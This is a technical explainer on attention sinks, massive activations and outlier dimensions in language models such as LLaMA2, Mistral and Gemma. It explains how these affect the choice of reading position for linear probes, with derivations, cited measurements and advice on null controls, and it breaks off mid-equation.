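# Attention sinks and massive activations as reading positions for probes

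## What a probe reads, and which tokens carry extreme activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal states to find out what information they hold. Training the probe does not change the model. For example, a researcher might run the model on a few thousand statements, half true and half false, record a vector of its internal activations for each one, and train a classifier to predict from that vector alone whether the statement is true. If the classifier also does well on new statements, the vectors carry information about truth, or at least about something correlated with truth in that dataset.

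The researcher has to choose which layer and token to copy the vector from. The choice of token matters because in most models a few tokens, mainly the first one and some full stops and line breaks, contain some values thousands of times larger than their other values, and these large values hardly change from one text to the next.

### Hidden states and linear probes

A tokenizer cuts a text into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The model turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer, and each number in the vector is an activation. Much of the evidence below comes from LLaMA2-7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. It has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

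Every layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the hidden state. Each adds its output to it, in a form that Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out for the LLaMA family:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i)), \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

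Here $F_i$ is block *i*, and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the norm, or length, of the vector $h$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). RMSNorm scales each block's input to a standard length, but the hidden state outside the block keeps its own length. Each block only adds to the hidden state, so what one block writes stays there until a later block cancels it.

An attention block runs several heads in parallel. Each head computes a query, a key and a value for every token, compares the query of token *i* with the key of token *j*, and uses softmax to turn the scores into positive weights $A_{i,j}$ that sum to one over *j*. The output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values. GPT- and LLaMA-style models use causal attention, in which a mask sets the weight to zero wherever *j* comes later than *i*, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. In the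 text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the hidden state at the first full stop can hold information about summer but not about winter at any layer, and the state at "Summer" depends only on that token.

A linear probe takes the hidden state $h_t^{\ell}$ of token *t* after layer $\ell$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_t^{\ell} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where *p* is the predicted probability that the text has the property in question, *w* holds one weight per dimension, and *b* is a single number. Training adjusts only *w* and *b*. The token *t* is the reading position. Many researchers read at the last token, since under causal attention no other token can draw on the whole text, and in ordinary prose the last token is very often a full stop.

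### Attention sinks

The term "attention sink" comes from work on running language models over endless text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested saving memory by keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens. On a 65,000-token book, LLaMA2-13B kept the latest 1,024 tokens and had a perplexity of 5,158 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token). Keeping the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced the perplexity to 5.40.

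Attention maps of LLaMA2-7B showed that, from the third layer on, heads directed much of their attention to the initial token. The meaning of the opening words mattered little, since perplexity was still only 5.60 when researchers replaced them with four line breaks. *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, a 2025 retrospective from MIT HAN Lab, traces the term "sink" to graph theory, where it means a node that receives flow and passes none on.

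An attention sink, then, is a token that receives far more attention from later tokens than its content explains. To put a number on this, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, average the attention that token *k* receives in one head:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T} A_{i,k}$$

*T* is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum starts at *k* because tokens before *k* cannot attend to it. In texts of 64 tokens, a head counts as a sink head for token *k* when $\alpha_k$ exceeds 0.3. If every token spread its attention evenly, the first token would score about 0.07, so the threshold is roughly four times the even share. By this measure, 92% of the heads in LLaMA2-7B have a sink at the first token, as do 99% in LLaMA3-8B and 77% in GPT2-XL. Sequences of random tokens still give 90% in LLaMA2-7B, and the chat version of that model differs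 from the base version by less than half a percentage point.

Other thresholds are in use, and they do not pick out the same tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds the average total over tokens by a given factor, which can be as high as 1,000. Since the weights of each attending token sum to one, that average is always 1, and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. With a factor of 1,000, no token can therefore qualify as a sink in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens.

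### Massive activations

Sink tokens usually also have unusual hidden states. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at a middle layer were far larger than the rest. These occurred in two fixed dimensions, 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and the first full stop or newline. In the example about summer and winter, those tokens are "Summer" and the full stop after "warm", but not the final full stop.

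The paper calls such values massive activations and loosely defines them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. The dimensions and tokens where they occur differ between models.

| Model | Dimensions | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415, 2533 | 2,622 | 0.2 | starting token; first full stop or newline |
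| LLaMA2-13B | 2100, 4743 | 1,264 | 0.4 | starting token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070, 3398 | 7,100 | 0.3 | starting token, delimiters, some words such as "and" and "of" |

GPT-2 and MPT behave like LLaMA2-13B. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, massive activations again spread more widely, over delimiters (tokens that separate pieces of text) and words of little meaning, which makes it harder to choose a safe reading position in advance. These results come from texts without a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which many tokenizers place before the text. In Mixtral, adding one moves some of the massive activations.

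A few extreme activations can dominate the vector a probe reads. The four largest values in LLaMA2-7B were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio of the first to the second is 1.69 and that of the third to the fourth is 1.68, as one would expect if two tokens carried the same pattern at different strengths. Over a larger sample, the two largest entries averaged 2,557 and −1,507, which alone would give a vector a norm of nearly 3,000. If all 4,096 entries equaled the median of 0.2, the norm would be about 13.

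Massive activations vary little relative to their size. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured a mean and standard deviation of 2,556.8 ± 141.0 for the largest activation and −1,507.0 ± 83.0 for the next largest in magnitude. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of the mean's magnitude, whereas the standard deviation for an activation of median size was larger than its mean (0.2 ± 0.3). In absolute terms, however, the largest activation varies about 470 times as much as the median one, and if a probe uses raw activations, its input includes all of that variation.

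LLaMA2-7B needs its massive activations but makes almost no use of their variation. Setting them to zero at the layer where they first appear lowered average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, while setting them to their averages gave 68.94%. The two dimensions that carry them therefore act like constants, and a probe can learn little about the text from them. The experiment does not show what the other 4,094 dimensions of the same token contain.

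### How the large values arise, persist and disappear

Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked massive activations through several models and found that they rise sharply in one or two early blocks, stay roughly level for many blocks, and fall abruptly near the end. The table below converts their block numbers into layers, counted from 1.

| Model | Layers | Rise in layer | Cancelled in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
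| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens that will become sinks have ordinary magnitudes after layer 1. The feed-forward block of layer 2 then writes the extreme values. The blocks in between add values typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller to those dimensions, so the extreme values barely change until the feed-forward block of layer 31 writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the hidden state to a normal range. A probe on the first full stop therefore reads a different kind of vector at layers 1, 15 and 32, and a result from one of these layers does not carry over to the others.

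The jump comes from the way a feed-forward block multiplies. In these models the block computes

$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h) \odot W_{\text{up}}h\big)$$

where *h* is the normalised state, the *W*s are learned matrices and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and presses large negative ones towards zero. If SiLU changes its input little, the block multiplies two linear functions of *h*, and each output dimension *k* becomes a quadratic function of *h*. For the few dimensions with massive activations, Sun and colleagues (2026) find that this function is close to $\lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$, with a very large factor $\lambda_k$ and a direction *s* that is nearly the same for all of them. A state that lines up with *s* sets off all these dimensions at once and in fixed proportions. Most tokens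 never line up with it.

The first token almost always produces massive activations. It can attend only to itself, so each early attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, which turns its state towards *s*. Of the 32,000 entries in LLaMA2-7B's vocabulary, 31,887 produce massive activations when they come first, but they rarely do so in later positions. Full stops and newlines produce them in a similar way, because many heads in the early layers make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

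Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute one step of this derivation. They compared the input and output of SiLU for first tokens in six models and found that the function left its input nearly unchanged only in LLaMA2-7B (a cosine similarity of 0.97, against 0.23 in Qwen2.5-1.5B). They identify the trigger for massive activations as a single dimension of the normalised state that enters the feed-forward block, number 310 in LLaMA2-7B and 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one LLaMA-3.2-1B example, dimension 894 of the first token had a value of 8.8 and no other dimension exceeded 2. When they fed random vectors into the block, massive activations appeared if the largest entry was in dimension 894, but not if it was in dimension 0 or 1742.

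Despite their dispute, the two accounts agree that the output grows with the square of one quantity, which works as a switch. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the jump in Qwen3-4B to one place, layer 7, where the learned scaling in RMSNorm and the feed-forward block act together. But the rise takes two layers in Qwen2.5-7B, and Mao and colleagues concede that some models spread the effect over several dimensions.

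In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden states of sink tokens point in varied directions before layer 2, but after the jump their cosine similarities are close to 1. Shi and colleagues report the same similarity across inputs for Qwen3-4B, which places no BOS token before the text, so a shared first token cannot explain it. However, two or three huge entries almost entirely determine the cosine similarity, and Sun and colleagues (2026) note that the remaining dimensions can still differ substantially. A high cosine similarity therefore doesn't show whether a probe can read those differences.

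This similarity also helps explain why these tokens attract attention. The massive activations dominate the norm that RMSNorm divides by, so the normalised hidden state is a nearly constant vector with a few non-zero entries. The token's key is therefore nearly constant too, and many heads learn queries that match it. But a token can be a sink without massive activations. When Mao and colleagues forced dimension 894 of the first token to a strongly negative value, the massive activations disappeared, but the token's average share of attention in the next layer fell only from 0.89 to about 0.46. Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model with an extra normalisation step, which reduced its largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but barely changed the proportion of sink heads. A researcher therefore cannot infer from high attention alone that a token's hidden state is abnormally large.

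Researchers disagree about why models develop sinks. Xiao and colleagues attribute them to softmax. The weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to fetch puts them on a sink, which amounts to doing nothing. Sun and colleagues (2024) see an implicit bias, because attention to the sink tokens adds nearly the same vector to every later token. A GPT-2 model that they trained with explicit learned biases in its attention developed no massive activations. Gu and colleagues also describe the sink's key as a bias, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used sigmoid attention without normalisation. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) argue that the sink comes first and the massive activation develops in response to it during training. Every token that attends to a sink sends gradients back through it, and a large norm dampens those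 gradients.

### Outlier dimensions

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier dimensions, which are large at most tokens rather than a few. Sun and colleagues (2024) searched LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B for outlier dimensions using a criterion from earlier work by Tim Dettmers and colleagues, which requires magnitudes above 6 at more than 6% of tokens and 25% of layers, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of which carries massive activations.

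Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, studied the last layer of eight models, where massive activations have usually disappeared. They call a dimension an outlier if its activation is among the most extreme 1% for at least half of 50,000 inputs. Each model has between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions, which in most of the models raise the scores of frequent next words such as "the" and "in". Setting pythia-12b's 36 outlier dimensions to zero reduced its next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and made it predict a wider range of words.

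In LLaMA2-7B, a researcher can avoid the massive activations by moving a probe's reading position from the first full stop to the word before it, but the outlier dimensions will remain.

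## The beginning-of-sequence token: a state that does not depend on the text

In a model with causal attention, the BOS token attends only to itself, so its state at every layer is identical across texts and a probe on it can learn nothing about the text. This holds whether or not the token carries massive activations. The sink tokens of the middle layers have states that are similar to one another but not identical.

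### Why the state is constant

Since the first token can attend only to itself, each head computes a single score $s_{1,1}$ for it, and softmax turns any single score into a weight of one:

$$A_{1,1} = \frac{e^{s_{1,1}}}{e^{s_{1,1}}} = 1$$

Each head therefore returns the first token's own value vector. Gu and colleagues write out the resulting update. With *m* counting the heads and $W_V$ and $W_O$ standing for a head's value and output matrices, it is

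$$a_1^{\ell} = \sum_m W_O^{\ell,m} W_V^{\ell,m}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_1^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_1^{\ell} = h_1^{\ell-1} + a_1^{\ell} + F^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_1^{\ell-1} + a_1^{\ell})\big)$$

The right-hand sides contain only the model's weights and the first token's state one layer earlier. Before the first layer, that state is the embedding of the BOS token, which is the same for every text. If the state after layer $\ell-1$ is the same for every text, so is the state after layer $\ell$. By induction, the first token's state is the same for every text at every layer.

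Positional information does not make the BOS token's state depend on the text. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the embedding, but the BOS token is always at position 1, so it gets the same vector in every text. The rotary encoding in LLaMA and Qwen models changes only the attention scores, and the first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is one whatever the score.

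If the constant state is *c*, a linear probe computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot c + b)$, which is the same for every text. A non-linear probe does no better, because any function of a constant is a constant. Logistic regression without a penalty on *b* fits *p* to the share of positive examples in the training set. If 70% of the statements are true, the probe outputs 0.7 for every statement, labels them all true and reaches 70% accuracy. On balanced classes it reaches 50%.

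AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is unaffected by the class split. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The 70 true and 30 false statements form 2,100 such pairs, all of which tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two classes' recall, is also 50%, since recall is 100% for one class and 0% for the other.

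The BOS token's hidden state is constant only for a fixed set of weights. When one experimenter continued training GPT-2 Small, its largest BOS activation fell from about 3,000 to about 1,000. If a dataset mixes hidden states from an original and a fine-tuned model, a probe on the BOS token can distinguish the two models, so it will seem to detect any property that occurs in only one of them.

### Fixed system prompts and other shared prefixes

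The same argument applies to every token in a shared prefix. A token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so if all inputs begin with the same tokens, the states of those tokens are the same in every input. A probe on the last token of a fixed 200-token system prompt is therefore as uninformative as one on the BOS token, even though the token may have an ordinary norm and no unusual share of attention. This also applies to fixed worked examples and template tokens before the user's message, but not to template tokens after the message, which can attend to it. The probes in *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) read the last token of the prompt, whose state can depend on everything before it.

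The prefix has to match token by token. If a system prompt contains the current date, prompts from different days match only up to the date. Some tokenizers also merge the end of a prefix with the beginning of the text that follows, so the prefix's last tokens can differ between texts.

A more serious problem arises when the prefix differs between classes. For example, a researcher might use one system prompt to elicit honest answers and another to elicit deceptive ones. The hidden states then differ from the first token at which the prompts differ, so a probe on the prompt can separate the classes perfectly. Such a probe has learned only which instruction the model received, because the answers come after the tokens it reads.

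### Models without a BOS token

Qwen and Pythia models place no BOS token before the text. The first token's state therefore depends only on that token, and a probe reading it can use only the identity of the first word or word piece. Any success above chance is a lexical leak, meaning it comes from the word at the reading position rather than the property probed.

Such a leak can be large. Take 100 true and 100 false statements that begin as follows:

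| First word | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The | 80 | 40 |
| A | 20 | 60 |

A probe that answers "true" after "The" and "false" after "A" gets 80 + 60 = 140 of the 200 statements right, so it reaches 70% accuracy without detecting truth. AUROC does not reveal the problem either. A true statement outscores a false one when the true one begins with "The" and the false one with "A", which has probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The two tie with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

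In general, the best possible accuracy on a dataset of *N* texts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} \max\big(n_{\text{true}}(w),\, n_{\text{false}}(w)\big)$$

where the sum runs over the first words *w*, and $n_{\text{true}}(w)$ and $n_{\text{false}}(w)$ count the true and false texts that begin with *w*. Real probes may fall short of this limit, especially in the middle layers, where massive activations make the states of different first words nearly parallel. If each first word begins equally many true and false statements, the limit is 50%.

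Adding a BOS token moves this leak one place to the right. The second token can attend only to the BOS token and itself, so its state again depends on only one word. A researcher who finds chance accuracy at the BOS token and reads from the next token instead would get up to 70% accuracy on the statements above.

A text-only baseline reveals the leak. As its lexical control, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the hidden states with counts of three- to five-character sequences from the text, weighted by rarity. For a probe on the first token, a table of first words is a sufficient baseline. If the probe does no better than the table, its score is no evidence that the model represents truth.

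*Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) describes a different check, a control task from John Hewitt and Percy Liang. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label, and the probe learns to predict that label wherever the word occurs. A good probe should do much better on the real task than on the control task. In the example, a probe that can tell "The" from "A" would score 100% on the control task and 70% on truth, which is 30 percentage points lower.

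### Is it the position or the BOS symbol?

In most of the models tested, the first position becomes a sink whatever token is there, so removing the BOS symbol does not let a researcher read the first word as an ordinary token.

Qwen3-4B is a clear case because it has no BOS token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how many of its heads give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. Their figures imply that about 1% of heads do so in layers 2 to 4, 24% in layers 5 to 8, and 85% from layer 9 on. The sink appears where the norm of the first token's state rises sharply.

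They also removed the BOS token from models that normally have one. The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink at the first position, over all layers and then from layer 3 on.

| Model | All layers, with BOS | All layers, without | From layer 3, with BOS | From layer 3, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.69 | 89.40 | 95.39 | 95.35 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.32 | 79.49 | 91.53 | 90.85 |
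| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.14 | 89.78 | 96.71 | 96.69 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.45 | 1.87 | 87.91 | 1.92 |

In the Llama models, removing the BOS token weakens the sink only in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the first word of the text replaces the BOS token as the sink almost completely. *House of Cards* (2024) reports the same pattern for massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. When a BOS token precedes a sentence about summer and winter, "Summer" loses its massive activations and the BOS token gains them. A BOS token placed in the middle or at the end of the sentence, after the first full stop, has none. Sun and colleagues (2024) likewise report in their appendix that adding a BOS token does not change which positions carry massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B.

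How can a model recognise the first position if rotary encoding adds no position vector to the hidden state? Peng and colleagues point to the length of the attention output. Suppose that all value vectors have length one and share a common component of size $\alpha$, while the rest of each vector points in a random direction. A token with attention weights $p_i$ then has an output *o* with an expected squared length of

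$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i^2\Big]$$

The first token puts all its attention on itself, so the sum of its squared attention weights is 1 and the output keeps its full length. A token that spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens has a sum of 0.1, and its output is shorter because vectors with different directions partly cancel when a head averages them. In the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, without a BOS token, the output has a length of 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 at the 65th. But the length is 0.82 at the second token, which is not a sink, so length alone can hardly be the signal. The output's direction, which is more consistent at the first token than elsewhere, probably matters as well. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Siquan Li and others, who turned a token in the middle of a text into a sink by stopping it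 from attending to earlier tokens. This is good evidence that the mask is responsible, since the token's identity and position stayed the same.

GPT-2 has a vector for each position, so the effect of the first token can be compared directly with the effect of its position. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, used 300 passages of English, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. Averaged over the heads of layers 4 to 11, 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a passage went to the first token. Setting the embedding of the BOS token to zero left 99.7% of that attention in place, while replacing the first position's vector with the second position's left 3.0% of it.

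Mistral is the exception because its sink depends on the BOS token. Peng and colleagues attribute this to sliding-window attention, in which later tokens cannot attend directly to the start of the text. However, Gu and colleagues trained small models with windowed attention and found a sink on the first token whenever the window was large enough. Training data may matter more. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained one model without a BOS token, and a sink still formed on the first token. They trained another with the BOS token always first, and removing the token reduced that model's proportion of sink heads from 90.84% to 0.05%. This fits Mistral but not the Llama models, which are also trained with a BOS token but keep their sink without it. Gu and colleagues also moved the sink by placing one fixed token second or third in every training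 text. The sink therefore usually forms at the first position, but a model can learn to rely on a particular token instead.

### Measurements on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B

The BOS state is constant, so one prompt is enough to measure it. When a BOS token precedes "The sale ends today. You won't want to miss it!", all three models have massive activations at the BOS token, and values at later tokens are typically about 100 times smaller.

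In GPT-2 Small (12 layers, 768 dimensions), the value in dimension 447 rises abruptly in an early feed-forward block and reaches about 3,000. Ran-Milo and colleagues trace this rise to the vector for position 1, which the first feed-forward block turns into extreme values in dimensions 138, 378 and 447. Llama 3.2 3B (28 layers, 3,072 dimensions) also has a sudden early rise, but to a lower level. In Gemma 2 2B (26 layers, 2,304 dimensions), the largest value grows gradually over all layers and reaches a level similar to GPT-2's. The growth may be gradual because Gemma normalises each block's output before adding it to the hidden state, which limits how much one block can contribute.

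The value in dimension 447 helps attract attention. Increasing it slightly after normalisation raised the attention to the BOS token in 99.9% of the heads and positions tested from layer 4 to layer 11.

Models vary in how much they depend on these values. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, set them to zero and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 8.05 to 102 in Gemma 2 2B, but changed by less than 1% in GPT-2. Gemma 2 2B is another model in which the symbol matters, because it has massive activations only when a BOS token is present.

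Replacing the massive activations with their averages left perplexity unchanged in all three models. Owen and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues before them, take such a result as a sign that the values do not depend on the input. But Owen and colleagues averaged first tokens separately from later ones. Because the BOS token's activations are constant, replacing them with their average changes nothing, so the test is informative only for later tokens.

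### Bidirectional encoders

The proof depends on the causal mask, so it fails for bidirectional encoders such as BERT. BERT places a special token, [CLS], before every text, and without a causal mask this token attends to every token in the text. Its embedding is still constant, so a probe on it would score at chance before the first layer, but from the first layer on, its state can hold information about the whole text. Classifiers built on BERT commonly read their answer from this token. The BERT classifier in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) does so, and in its later layers importance tends to concentrate on [CLS].

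Good results from probing BERT's first token therefore do not transfer to GPT or LLaMA. Some other models let the tokens of a prompt attend to one another in both directions and apply the causal mask only to what follows, so their first token can also hold information about the prompt.

### The BOS probe as a null control

A probe on the BOS token must fail, so it makes a useful null control. The researcher runs the full procedure with the same texts, labels and code, and changes only the reading position. On a balanced test set, accuracy should be exactly 50% and AUROC exactly 0.5, apart from small rounding differences between batches. Even 51% accuracy needs an explanation, whereas most other null controls scatter around chance and could score 53% by luck.

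If a probe on the BOS token appears to perform better than chance, a padding or indexing error may be making it read another token. Other possible causes are a BOS token missing from some texts, hidden states from more than one model, or an encoder without a causal mask. If accuracy is 70% but AUROC is 0.5, the classes are unbalanced.

Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data and trains on the rest, can produce scores below chance. Suppose there are 100 true and 100 false statements, and one is held out at a time. When a true statement is held out, the training set contains 99 true and 100 false ones, so the probe predicts "false", and vice versa. It therefore scores 0%. Holding out equal numbers of both classes each time prevents this.

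A BOS probe cannot reveal overfitting, because a constant input gives the probe nothing to memorise. Two other controls are better suited to this. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* describes a shuffled-label control, which permutes the training labels but leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) uses a control that keeps the labels but replaces the hidden states with random 768-dimensional vectors, drawn with the same standard deviation as the real ones. In both cases the probe can fit accidental patterns in the training data, but these should not carry over to a fair test.

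A probe that reads many positions at once needs another control. Some positions may have more positive labels than others, so the probe can score well by identifying which position a state comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this by shuffling labels only among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate. All 50 probes at the layers examined beat this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A BOS probe could not have ruled out this use of position, because it reads only one position.

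## The first full stop or newline, with and without a BOS token

A full stop comes after text, so unlike the BOS token it can hold information about that text. It can also carry massive activations, depending on the model, whether another full stop or newline comes before it, and whether the text begins with a BOS token.

The example throughout is "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." A probe can read information about only the first sentence at the first full stop, but about both sentences at the second.

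### Which token carries the massive activations

*House of Cards* tested this input without a BOS token and with one at the start, in the middle or at the end. It recorded the hidden states after a middle layer (layer 16 in Mistral-7B) and the attention in the next layer. Owen and colleagues compared other models with and without a BOS token, but plotted only the largest magnitudes in each layer, not the tokens they belong to. The last three rows of the table come from Owen and colleagues, and the others come from *House of Cards*.

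| Model | Affected token without BOS | Affected token with BOS first |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | "Summer" and first full stop | BOS and first full stop |
| LLaMA2-13B | "Summer" | BOS |
| LLaMA3-8B and 70B | "Summer" | BOS |
| Phi-3-mini and medium | "Summer" | BOS |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | first full stop | BOS |
| Mixtral-8x7B | first full stop | BOS |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | none | BOS |
| Gemma-2-27B | no single token | BOS |
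| Gemma-7B | none | some token, not identified |
| Gemma-3-1B, 4B and 12B | some token, smaller values | some token, larger values |
| OLMo-2-7B | none | none |

The second full stop does not appear in the table. Most rows come from this one input, so they show what can happen in a model rather than what always happens. The LLaMA2 rows are better supported, because Sun and colleagues (2024) found the same locations in 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each.

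### LLaMA2-7B and its relatives

In LLaMA2-7B, a text without a full stop or newline has massive activations only at its starting token. In the example, adding a BOS token moves one pair of massive activations from the starting token, "Summer", to the BOS token, but leaves the other pair at the first full stop. With or without a BOS token, a probe at the first full stop in the middle layers therefore reads a vector in which dimensions 1415 and 2533 are much larger than all the others. A probe at the second full stop reads a vector of ordinary size.

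Attention maps usually show which full stop is affected. An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* that over 95% of the activation outliers in LLaMA2-7B are at tokens that also receive unusually large amounts of attention. These tokens are mostly starting tokens and tokens with little meaning, such as the full stop. Their value vectors are unusually small, so they add little to the tokens that attend to them.

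LLaMA2-13B has the same tokenizer as LLaMA2-7B but no massive activations at either full stop. A probe at the first full stop therefore reads an extreme state in the 7B model and an ordinary one in the 13B model, so a difference in accuracy between them may have nothing to do with how well the larger model represents the property.

In the LLaMA3 models, too, neither full stop has massive activations. In LLaMA3-8B, a BOS token in the middle or at the end of the input has massive activations in the same dimensions as one at the start, whereas in the LLaMA2 models a BOS token in those later positions has none.

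### Mistral and Mixtral

In Mistral-7B without a BOS token, the first full stop has the massive activations and "Summer" has none. With a BOS token, that token has them instead of the full stop. Two probes for the same full stop in the same text can therefore be trained on very different vectors if only one setup adds a BOS token.

In Mistral, when the BOS token comes after the first full stop, both tokens have massive activations. The full stop keeps its massive activations because a later token cannot change an earlier token's state. But the BOS token develops them even though the full stop already has them, so the model is not simply limited to one such token per text.

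The sources disagree about whether Mistral's starting token has massive activations. Sun and colleagues (2024) list it among the affected tokens. *House of Cards* reports none there, although its appendix on early-layer attention lists "Summer" as a sink. Both papers used version 0.1 of the model, so a difference in version cannot explain the disagreement.

Two measurements on version 0.3 suggest that the starting token is ordinary. Peng and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of heads have a sink at the first position when the BOS token is missing. Owen and colleagues still found massive activations without a BOS token, and setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.00 to 1.8 million. If the model still depends on massive activations but hardly attends to its first token, those activations are probably on a later token, and a delimiter is the obvious candidate.

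*House of Cards* reports that Mixtral behaves like Mistral, with values about ten times as large. But Sun and colleagues (2024) found that only some of Mixtral's massive activations move to the BOS token, so a researcher using Mixtral cannot assume that a BOS token makes the first full stop ordinary.

Owen and colleagues saw a similar fallback in a one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model that they trained with a BOS token before every document. With the BOS token, attention concentrated on it in all layers. Without it, attention split between the first token and the full stop.

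### Gemma

Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have no massive activations without a BOS token. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, adding a BOS token at any position produces massive activations at that token, but not at either full stop. In Gemma-2-27B, some dimensions are large at every token, as outlier dimensions are. In one dimension, the activation at a BOS token is more than ten times as large as at the other tokens if the BOS token comes first, but not if it comes later.

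Leaving out the BOS token when probing Gemma removes the extreme values, but it also makes the model worse at predicting text, as Owen and colleagues' perplexity measurements on Wikipedia show.

| Model | Perplexity with BOS | Perplexity without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 11.67 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
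| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 5.00 |

Gemma-7B can't predict text without its BOS token, so we can learn little about the model in normal use by probing its hidden states when the token is missing. LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B predict text just as well without the token.

In the Gemma-3 models, massive activations remain without a BOS token but are much smaller. They do not always fall on delimiters. Owen and colleagues found them in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B at ordinary words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold". In the example, "cold" comes just before the second full stop, so moving a probe from a full stop to the preceding word can place it on another massive activation.

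Gemma-3's values can also exceed 65,504, the largest number that 16-bit float16 can hold, so running the model in that format may produce infinities in the hidden states. Owen and colleagues used 32-bit numbers for these models.

### Why a full stop can behave like a first token

As noted earlier, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that full stops attend mostly to themselves in many early heads, although the mask would let them attend to earlier tokens. If $x_j$ is the normalised state of token *j*, the attention block adds the following to token *i*:

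$$a_i = \sum_m \sum_{j \le i} A_{i,j}^m\, W_O^m W_V^m x_j \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_m W_O^m W_V^m\Big) x_i \quad \text{if } A_{i,i}^m \approx 1 \text{ in every head } m$$

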